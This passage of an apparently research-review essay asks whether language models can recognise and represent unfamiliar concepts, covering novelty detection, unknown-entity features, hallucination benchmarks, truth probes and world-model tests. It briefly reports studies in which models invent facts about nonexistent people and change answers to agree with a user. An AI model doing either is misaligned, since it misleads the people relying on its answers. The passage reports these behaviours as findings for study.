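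Modern models are far more capable, but they have read about the discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much this matters. A 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing evidence. The test used three episodes from the history of science and two that the researchers invented. With the real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced all the names but kept the statistics, it was right in 48%, compared with 50% for guessing.

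The researchers conclude that the model behaved as if it was recalling the answers instead of judging the evidence, but some of their results fit this conclusion less well. Naming also raised the model's accuracy on the constructed episodes, from 25% to 83%. The model presumably could not have remembered those episodes, so the names must have carried other hints. And it chose Einstein's account over Lorentz's every time, even when the accounts were disguised, perhaps because it recognised the physics.

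In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are structurally unable to make discoveries like Einstein's. He grants that a modern model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions. But Einstein had very little data that conflicted with the old theory, so he could not have reached those assumptions by generalising from observations. Zahavy calls the missing ability abduction, which means inventing a new hypothesis to explain something, and thinks models may need simulations of the physical world to acquire it.

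The historical argument doesn't establish what a language model can do, though it is convincing about Einstein. A model trained to predict text may learn to produce new hypotheses because its training text contains many examples of people proposing them. In May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. This counts against the general claim that AI systems cannot form new concepts. Zahavy could still hold that inventing the basic assumptions of a physical theory is different.

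Mullainathan and colleagues also found a case where a model learned from data without forming the concept that explains it. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

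## Whether a model can tell that a concept is new to it

If someone asked the 1930 model what a fission bomb is, saying that it had never heard of one would be a better answer than a confident story about radium. But the model could give the same reply about an invented film or a misspelt name. To have a belief about fission, the model would have to represent what is new about it, which is more than registering that it is unfamiliar. Image classifiers can register that something is unfamiliar while representing very little of what is new about it, and the evidence mostly suggests that the same is true of language models.

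### Missing features and new features

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as dogs and trains. It scores each category much as a language model scores tokens, by multiplying the picture's feature activations by the category's weights and adding the results. If even the highest score is low, the picture probably shows something that isn't on the list.

In 2022 the computer scientists Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why this works. They suggested that the scores fall mainly because the features the network has learned to detect are absent, not because it has detected new ones.

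For example, a classifier might compute its score for "dog" as 3 × fur + 3 × snout and its score for "train" as 4 × wheels + 2 × rails. A photograph of a dog that activates fur and snout at 2 each has a dog score of 12. A photograph of an octopus might activate only snout, at 0.5, so its highest score is 1.5. This low score correctly marks the octopus as new, but the network has no feature for tentacles, and a jellyfish could produce the same score. If the dog and the octopus appear in one photograph, the highest score is at least 12, so it doesn't reveal that anything is new.

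Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten categories in a standard image set. Pictures from those categories strongly activated about ten features on average, while pictures from the other four strongly activated about six. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each picture to see which features depended on the object and which on the background. They then tested the network on 857 pictures of things it had not been trained to classify, such as cats, cars and sofas. The picture with the lowest top score lost about 7.5 points, 6.2 of them because features that normally raise the score were only weakly active. Features of this kind also accounted for almost all the variation in score across the 857 pictures.

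The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen new picture looks more novel to the model than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Blurring the familiar objects lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.54, because they now looked new too. In a different set of images, training on 80 extra categories raised the score from 0.76 to 0.89, even though none of those categories appeared in the test. The extra training gives the network more features, so more of them can be missing when it sees something new.

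The failure with two objects in one picture is their inference from the mechanism, and they did not test it. Other researchers have observed a related failure, in which classifiers often mistake new categories for old ones that closely resemble them, with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

Dietterich and Guyer predicted that category scores would detect novelty better than the distance between a picture's activations and those of known categories. The scores did better in their tests, by 0.88 to 0.60 on the first set of images. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports the opposite for an electronic nose that identifies plant diseases by smell. The network was more confident about two unknown pathogens than about the known ones, but a distance measured in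 one of its inner layers detected new pathogens with a score of 0.97. The network's activity therefore contained evidence of novelty that its output did not reflect.

This can happen because a feature with a weight near zero has almost no effect on a category's score. In the invented example, a dog on wheels gets the full score for "dog", although the wheels feature is active. *COSTARR* (2025) introduces a method that uses the features before and after the category weights suppress them. This method could detect an unexpected combination of known features, such as fur and wheels, but it would still have no feature for tentacles.

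Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to score new features directly. They used a type of network whose calculation for a given picture reduces to a single list of weights, which shows how much the network used each part of the picture. They then compared this list with the picture:

novelty = 1 − cos(angle between the picture and the weights)

The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so the novelty score is high when the picture contains a lot that the network could not use. Combining this with a familiarity score reduced the number of missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests. The average improvement was small. On a scale where 100 is perfect detection, the combined method's results on eight sets of images average 94.6, compared with 93.9 for the best earlier method. (Sivaprasad and Fritz give their own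 average as 95.3, which doesn't match the eight results they list.)

For small visual defects, the method can also show where in the picture the unexplained part is. This is closer to detecting novelty itself than a low category score is. But the method's score measures what the network's learned features leave unexplained, so the method could locate the tentacles without representing them as tentacles.

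*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) describes a system that detects something new in a wildlife photograph, and then also identifies the type of novelty and chooses a response. However, it learns the types from known examples of novelty, so people have already supplied the categories it uses to describe what is new.

### Known names and default refusals

Language models have internal features that seem to track whether they know about something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for units that were active for one group but not the other, and kept those that made this distinction for all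 four kinds of name.

One unit was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". Another was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The units for unknown names were also active more often for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This resembles the 1930 model's situation on a small scale, except that a new song is only a new example of a familiar concept rather than a new concept.

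The researchers also strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the smaller model, which made it refuse almost all of 100 questions, and made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. These changes were about twice as large as the model's ordinary activity, so on their own they might show only that a strong disturbance changes the answer. But when the researchers adjusted the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" pattern, it refused far less often. The model evidently uses this pattern to decide whether to answer.

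The autoencoders were trained on the model as it was before conversational training. The model therefore learned to distinguish known from unknown names by predicting text, and later training seems to have connected this distinction to refusal.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report what they call signs of primitive "metacognitive" circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reader's review of the paper explains that the model refuses by default, as if every name were unfamiliar, and that features for known names suppress the refusal. "Michael Jordan" activates these features, so the model answers. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may also be familiar enough to activate them, even when the model lacks the requested fact, and the model then invents an answer. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying insight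 into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their diagrams greatly simplify the model.

The default refusal fits the familiarity hypothesis well. The model refuses because recognition is absent, and a partly familiar name can prevent the refusal just as the dog in the photograph hides the octopus. The unit for unknown names looks like a counterexample, since it becomes *more* active when something is new. But a network can build such a unit out of absence:

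unfamiliar = the larger of 0 and (name − recognition)

Suppose any name gives the first quantity a value of 5. If recognition is 5 for Michael Jordan and 1 for Wilson Brown, the unit's activity is 0 for Jordan and 4 for Brown. Dietterich and Guyer describe a similar arrangement in image networks, in which a feature is active until a familiar pattern reduces its activity. Ferrando and colleagues did not show that Gemma calculates its "unknown" signal this way. But the same unit responds to invented players, films and songs, which suggests that it does not represent what is new about any of them.

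Gemma still differs from the image classifiers in an important way, because it has a separate internal state that tracks its lack of knowledge and affects what it does, whereas a low category score is a by-product of sorting pictures. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, there is a good case for calling this state belief-like, because it is fairly accurate, it works across several subjects, and the model uses it. However, its content is something like "I can't recall facts about this name". Ferrando and colleagues caution that the state may be specific to recalling facts and need not indicate any other kind of self-knowledge.

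A model can also be familiar with a name without having knowledge about the person. It might recognise an obscure footballer's name, for example, but be unable to answer questions about him. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) therefore compares famous names with obscure real names and plausible invented ones, and separately measures how often Polish models answer correctly.

### Invented terms with familiar parts

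"Fission bomb" would be a difficult case for a familiarity signal. The 1930 model's training data would include "fission" in biology texts and "bomb" almost everywhere, so the model might not detect that the combination was new.

Jung and Gonen (2026) built *PHANTOMBENCH* from invented terms and names, which they made by recombining pieces of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They removed any that appeared in a text collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, which left 62,411. They then asked 23 models questions about them and counted an answer as a hallucination unless the model held back in some way, such as by saying it was unsure.

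The table gives the percentage of hallucinations for a sample of invented terms.

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rejected almost all the terms when asked whether they existed, but explained about two in five of them when asked what they meant. Models therefore often have enough information to doubt a term but do not use that information when a question assumes the term is real. However, some of the low figures may reflect general caution, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B also tended to withhold explanations of common, real terms more often than other models did.

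The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents whether a question has an answer, but this representation is separate from its tendency to decline to answer.

The models also treated invented terms much like rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of term, the rate at which models held back on invented terms correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare terms, but only at 0.31 with the rate for common ones. We would expect this if the models respond to unfamiliarity, since rare and invented terms are both unfamiliar to them.

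Some models replaced an invented term with a real one without saying so. For example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" might explain the "death-inducing signaling complex", a real group of proteins in cells. Similarly, the 1930 model could explain fission in cells when asked about fission in atoms, and its answer would give no sign that atomic fission was new to it.

PhantomBench measures whether models signal that a term is new to them, but a model that fails to do so may still understand the term. For example, someone who knows that levamisole is a drug could reasonably guess that the benchmark's invented term "levamisole dermatitis" means skin inflammation caused by the drug. If a model presents that meaning as a guess, Jung and Gonen count the answer as holding back. If it states the same meaning as a fact, they count the answer as a hallucination, even though the model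 has combined the same two concepts in both cases.

### Internal signals and stated doubt

A model can also respond differently to true and invented material without expressing doubt. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a model with 318 million parameters entirely on Classical Chinese and gave it three groups of 92 historical prompts. The first group described real events, and the second described invented ones, such as a Tang emperor sending an army against the Arab Empire. The third combined a real event with an invented detail, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

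They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits. A perplexity of 32 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

| Prompts | Average perplexity | Equivalent surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 31.3 | about 5.0 bits |
| Invented events | 74.7 | about 6.2 bits |
| Real events with an invented detail | 132.8 | about 7.1 bits |

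The researchers also asked the model questions and counted phrases such as "I do not know" and "I have not heard". These appeared in 8.3% of its answers on familiar subjects and only 3.5% of its answers on unfamiliar ones. In old Chinese texts, officials often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and the model had learned this convention. The difference in rates is only suggestive, because it is based on seven measurements from successive stages of a single training run.

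Chen and colleagues also tested seven English and Japanese models. Six of the eight models had higher surprisal on invented history than on real history, but none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar subjects. One English model completed a sentence about the population of Mars with a figure of 6.6 billion.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs explicit training to say "I don't know". This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that conversational training made use of an existing signal. But the largest model Chen's team tested had only 1.56 billion parameters, and the team detected doubt by searching for set phrases.

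The claim that these models "know" that they don't know is too strong. A model can show higher surprisal at an invented event without having any internal state about its own knowledge. It may not even need to know much history. The phrase "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", from one of the real prompts, appeared 40 times in the training text, while the phrase about attacking the Arab Empire never appeared. Presenting the art of flying to an emperor would also be unusual no matter who did it.

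Examples in the study's supplement show how familiar wording can hide a new concept. A question about Bitcoin had a perplexity of about 4,200, but a question about outer space had a perplexity of 29.5, slightly below the average for real events. The modern Chinese term for outer space consists of two old characters that mean roughly "great emptiness", and the model replied with a philosophical passage about the void. The question also used a traditional question-and-answer form, which would have lowered its perplexity. Even so, the example shows that a model can mistake a modern concept for an old one without unusually high perplexity.

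If a model's own statements are unreliable, a separate program might be better at detecting new concepts. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, built a detector that compares each new item with the concepts a user has taught the system. If none are similar, the detector prompts a language model to say that the item is new and ask for an explanation.

Mouchon repeatedly drew 15 taught concepts and 15 untaught ones and measured how well different signals separated them, on the same scale as the image tests:

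| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Separate detector | 0.966 |
| Model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 0.618 |
| Probability the model gives to "yes, I know" compared with "no" | 0.292 |

The lowest score, 0.292, means that the model tended to be *more* confident about the untaught concepts than about the taught ones. Mouchon explains this score by saying that the model was as confident about invented concepts as about real ones, but equal confidence would give a score of about 0.5. The comparison also favours the detector, because "known" means that the concept is in the detector's store. The language model had learned from other data and may have known some of the people and places nobody had taught the system.

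The experiment is better evidence that a simple comparison with stored examples can detect novelty than that language models are bad at detecting it. The detector flags a concept as new when it finds no match, so it too registers an absence. The system learns what the new concept is only when a person explains it. After users taught it 50 facts and it moved them into long-term storage, it recalled 99.2% of them.

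### A broad signal that something is wrong

Unfamiliar material can affect a model's judgement of things it already knows. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 21 models lists of 100 statements and then asked whether a separate, true statement was correct. Some lists contained statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others contained statements about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

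The researchers counted how often a model stopped accepting a true statement that it had accepted without the list. For statements about cities, the median was 27% after the fictional lists and 51% or 53% after the invented ones, depending on how the researchers had made up the names. For definitions of words, it was 34% after the fictional lists and 49% or 67% after the invented ones.

The models evidently respond differently to familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions. But a list about Norminsk gives no reason to doubt that Surat is in India. The models may have taken the strange names as a sign that the next statement was also made up, or become less reliable after reading so much nonsense. Either way, the unfamiliar names affected the models' responses broadly rather than leading to a specific conclusion about Norminsk. Dies and colleagues also note that they could only estimate what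 was familiar to each model because they had no access to the training data.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested whether a model that notices a problem can tell what kind it is. Gemma 3 4B had to label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising a real question without self-contradiction). It chose the expected label 55% of the time. It recognised 31 of 32 paradoxes, such as "This sentence is false", but it also labelled 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements as paradoxical.

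Lee concludes that Gemma can more readily detect that a statement is hard to read coherently than detect why. Of the 85 statements, 68 were not coherent, so a model that rejected everything would have been right 80% of the time. Gemma was right about whether a statement was coherent 82% of the time, and it accepted only 7 of the 17 coherent statements.

The model's internal activity provides better evidence. A probe separated coherent statements from the others with 79% accuracy, averaged across the two groups, while programs that used only the statements' length or wording reached at most 54%. Lee tested the probe on families of statements that were not in its training data. But every coherent statement was an altered version of a puzzle, so the probe might have detected some other difference between the puzzles and the altered versions. Lee also did not change the activity to test whether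 the model used it.

### What an unfamiliarity signal is about

Suppose that the 1930 model reads a report from Hiroshima and its "unfamiliar" signal becomes active. Let U stand for this signal, and compare two possible causes that the model has never read about, a fission bomb and an unknown gas. The rule for updating gives

P(fission | U) / P(gas | U) = [P(fission) / P(gas)] × [P(U | fission) / P(U | gas)]

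If both causes are equally likely to produce the signal, the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, even for an observer who has both concepts. A signal that means only "unfamiliar" provides no evidence about which unfamiliar thing has happened.

This fits the view that a model can't have a credence without the relevant concept. The signal could give the model a reason to put more credence in the catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on its list is true. It could also support a belief about the model's own ignorance, but neither of these is a belief about fission. The signal might not even become active, since the model is already familiar with flashes, illnesses and ruined cities.

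If a model can form beliefs about a new concept by combining known ones, a signal that the concept is unfamiliar is much less important. The model may understand "a bomb that splits the nuclei of atoms" and have a credence about it whether or not it recognizes the phrase as new, just as people understand the question about elephants and bowling. The signal might still help by leading the model to ask for a definition or work out the meaning from the parts instead of substituting a more familiar idea.

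On the translation view, an unfamiliar word is weak evidence of a missing concept. When Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, the word did not yet exist, so he would not have recognised it, but he already had many beliefs about the gas. Similarly, the 1930 model could register "nuclear fission" as unfamiliar while encoding something close to it as energy from radium.

The experiments therefore suggest that some models have a belief-like state about their own ignorance, at least their ignorance of names. For a model to also have a belief about fission, its activity would have to distinguish fission from other unfamiliar things, and that difference would have to affect its later answers.

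## How to test whether a model can represent a state

Researchers could look for that difference in the 1930 model's internal activity, in its answers, or in how quickly it learns. In each case, a success would be stronger evidence than a failure, because failing to find a representation of fission, for example, might only mean that the search was poor.

Suppose a method finds a concept 30% of the time when a model has it, and reports one by mistake 5% of the time when the model lacks it (the numbers are invented). Starting from even odds,

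P(has the concept | found) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 86%

P(has the concept | not found) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.95) ≈ 42%

The failed search barely changes the probability that the 1930 model has a concept of fission. If the method found 95% of the concepts a model has, a failure would lower that probability to 5%. So before concluding anything from a failed search for fission, researchers should run the same search for concepts the model almost certainly has, preferably rare ones, and count how many it finds.

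### Probes that learn the answer themselves

To train a probe for fission, one could write several hundred descriptions of explosions, some caused by fission and the rest by radium or ordinary explosives. The model reads each description, and one records its activity h at some layer. A linear probe calculates

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W is a list of weights, b is a constant, and g turns the result into a probability that the description involves fission. Training adjusts W and b until the predictions match the labels, and one then tests the probe on new descriptions.

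A probe's success is hard to interpret because its labels come from people who have the concept. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a model's activity preserves everything about the text, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough examples. The probe would then have learned about fission from the labels, and we could learn little about the model from its success.

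Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the probe a second task that the model can't have solved for it. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech, using 45 categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same in every sentence. Nothing in the model corresponds to these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. These are their results for ELMo, an older language model:

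| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the largest probe could also memorise nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

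Random labels are an imperfect comparison for tasks that depend on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, whereas its control label never changes. The best probe for the control task therefore just memorises each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring description length instead, which reflects both how accurate a probe is and how much effort it needs.

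Researchers still use control tasks, but now tailor them more closely to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning would work. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better than their shuffled-label versions.

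Another control changes what the labels mean. According to Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, Charles Jin of MIT trained a language model on programs that steer a simulated robot, then used a probe to read off the robot's position and direction. Jin then changed the meanings of the commands. If the probe had been computing the position and direction itself, it should have adapted. The probe did not adapt, which suggests that the language model was tracking the robot.

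### Removing and transplanting a representation

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. The model might never use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) addresses this by removing the information and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. If w is the probe's direction, the new activity is

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the new activity is (0, 4). The probe can no longer read anything along w, while the rest of the activity is unchanged.

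Any damage to a model's activity may make it perform worse. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore recommends comparing the effect of removing the information being tested with the effect of removing an equal amount of random information, and checking that putting the original information back restores the model's performance.

If removing "fission" changed the 1930 model's predictions about survivors more than random removal did, the model would probably be using that information. If nothing changed, the model might still be using a second copy of it. Removal can also leave some of the information behind or damage other concepts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings.

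Researchers can also transplant information from one description to another. Suppose the 1930 model reads about an ordinary bomb, and researchers replace the part of its activity that lies along the probe's direction with the corresponding part from a description of a fission bomb. If the model then predicts that survivors will fall ill weeks later, the transplanted part carries information the model uses. Researchers made a similar edit in the Othello experiment to change a square from black to white. But an edit can also produce the expected prediction in an unintended way, so a convincing test would check several consequences of fission, including some that radium doesn't share.

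### Truth probes

If a probe for truth could detect whether a model treats a sentence as true, researchers could apply it to "a fission bomb destroyed the city" and might not need a probe for fission.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods on Meta's LLaMA 30b. The first trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. These probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts, which were not in their training data. They were right only 37 to 41% of the time on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to only 53–60%.

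The second method needs no labels. It gives a probe a statement and its negation, and rewards it for assigning them probabilities p₊ and p₋ that add up to 1 and are far apart. Training minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to its negation gets a perfect score of 0, although it is right only about half the time. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes often learned this rule. The probes' accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

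They also doubted that better data would solve the problem. People can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and on those statements "true" and "true and commonly believed" almost always coincide. In the 1930 model, a probe trained on the settled facts of the time might measure either property. The two would differ on the question of interest, because uranium nuclei could split but nobody believed it.

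A probe's output also may not be the model's own credence. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what the uncle believes. Levinstein and Herrmann cite Harding's proposal that an internal pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it can misrepresent the property. The reversed advice fails the second condition because the uncle doesn't act on it.

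Truth probes have improved since 2023. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-32B that separated true from false statements perfectly, whether or not the statements were negated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a probe's accuracy on negated statements depends on its layer. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, they labelled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. They got both simple and negated statements right only in the middle layers.

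This can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that the choice of language model may matter too. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth probes became unreliable when checking a statement required several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Checking a statement about a fission bomb might well require several steps if the model has to assemble the concept first.

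A model may have a general representation of truth even if a truth probe fails on one kind of statement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained separate probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four subjects, but did little better than guessing when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the types of data together worked on every type, so there was a general direction that the narrower training had failed to find. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which one probe scored almost 0 and another scored 1 on the same activity, where guessing would score 0.5.

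Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model used the directions they had found. Strengthening directions specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers, but strengthening the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may therefore not rely on the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

It is also still unclear what these probes measure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that its truth probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is, especially for plausible falsehoods that people in some past era believed. It also found that the direction separating an era's beliefs from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is some evidence that a probe can distinguish "true" from "believed at the time", but the result does not come from a model trained only on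 old text.

### Whether a model treats equivalent histories alike

Some tests need no access to a model's internal activity. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses processes with a fixed list of states, in which the current state and the next token determine the next state. Two histories should allow the same continuations if they end in the same state, and should differ in at least one continuation, possibly several tokens long, if they end in different states.

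Imagine a box that starts with two matches, and a log that records each minute as "wait" or "strike". The box has three possible states: two matches left, one left, or none.

| Log so far | Matches left | Can "strike" come next? | Can "strike, strike" come next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 2 | yes | yes |
| strike | 1 | yes | no |
| wait, strike | 1 | yes | no |
| strike, strike | 0 | no | no |

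"Wait" is always legal, so a model that always predicts it passes any test of whether its predicted next word is legal, even if it doesn't track the matches. Testing which words the model allows next still can't distinguish two matches from one, because "strike" and "wait" are both legal in either state. The test has to cover two more strikes, which are legal only if two matches are left.

Vafa and colleagues' compression test takes two histories that end in the same state, such as "strike" and "wait, strike", and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A model that counted minutes instead of matches, and allowed strikes only in the first two minutes, would fail because it would allow another strike after "strike" but not after "wait, strike". The distinction test takes histories that end in different states, such as "wait" and "strike", and checks whether the model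 identifies the continuations that are allowed after one but not the other. A model that allowed everything would pass the compression test but fail this one. Since language models give every token some probability, the researchers counted a token as allowed if its probability was above 1%.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Some models learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and others from slight variations on those routes or from random routes.

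| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression score | Share of real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Varied shortest | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route between 97% of new pairs of points, but it often treated two ways of reaching the same place as if they led to different places. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were detours. But a map reconstructed from its routes contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

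Large language models from that time had similar problems with puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21% for compression. The highest compression score was 53%, for a version of Qwen 1.5, although the paper's text says no model scored above 40%.

The Manhattan results also show that a model can fail a behavioural test without lacking the relevant information. In every trained model, a probe could recover the current intersection at least 91% of the time, so the information was present even where the model used it inconsistently.

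To test for fission in a similar way, we could describe the same fission bomb in several ways and check whether the 1930 model predicts the same consequences each time. We would then compare a fission bomb with a large load of ordinary explosive, which wouldn't make survivors fall ill weeks later. To distinguish fission from radium, we would need to ask something else, such as whether uranium would work as well. But there is no complete list of states and permitted continuations for English, so the test could cover only the consequences we thought to include.

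### How a model extrapolates from a few examples

A model might pass all these tests on familiar material without using the same states to learn anything new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe to test this. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. The probe involves training the model further on a small invented dataset and examining its predictions for new cases. It does not read internal activity, despite its name.

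In the matchbox example, one could label logs "red" if one match is left and "blue" otherwise, then train the model on a few of them, including "strike", which is red. If the model generalises by the number of matches, it should also label "wait, strike" red. One repeats this with many random ways of assigning colours to the three states, and calculates two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

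distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A test must measure both whether a model respects state and whether it distinguishes between states, because a model that labelled everything red would score perfectly on the first and as badly as possible on the second.

In the researchers' main experiment, a model learned to predict planets' movements without learning Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, or 20 billion tokens. On new orbits, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on 100 small datasets whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

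They also trained the model to predict gravitational forces directly. In Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as training data, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

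This is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without forming a concept it can apply elsewhere. The network may still have contained something corresponding to mass or distance, since a different fine-tuning method might have made better use of what it had learned.

When a transformer trained to predict Othello moves learned new tasks, it scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A network with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks, so learning to predict moves had not helped on either measure. The models trained on moves tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. Yet in other experiments, probes could read almost every square of the board from a model's activity. A network can evidently contain detailed information about a state and still make little use of it when it learns a new task.

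### Contradictions caused by a missing concept

The tests so far require knowing which concept to look for. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether a set of concepts can show signs that it is incomplete.

In one thought experiment, a traveller thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by two distances, one to the North Pole and one to the South Pole. Getting closer to one pole has always meant getting further from the other. If the Earth is a sphere with a radius of 1 and the traveller starts on the equator, each pole is π/2, or about 1.57, away along the surface. Suppose the traveller digs halfway to the centre and measures both distances along a smaller sphere at that depth. Both have shrunk to about 0.79, which makes no sense to the traveller until they have the concept of depth.

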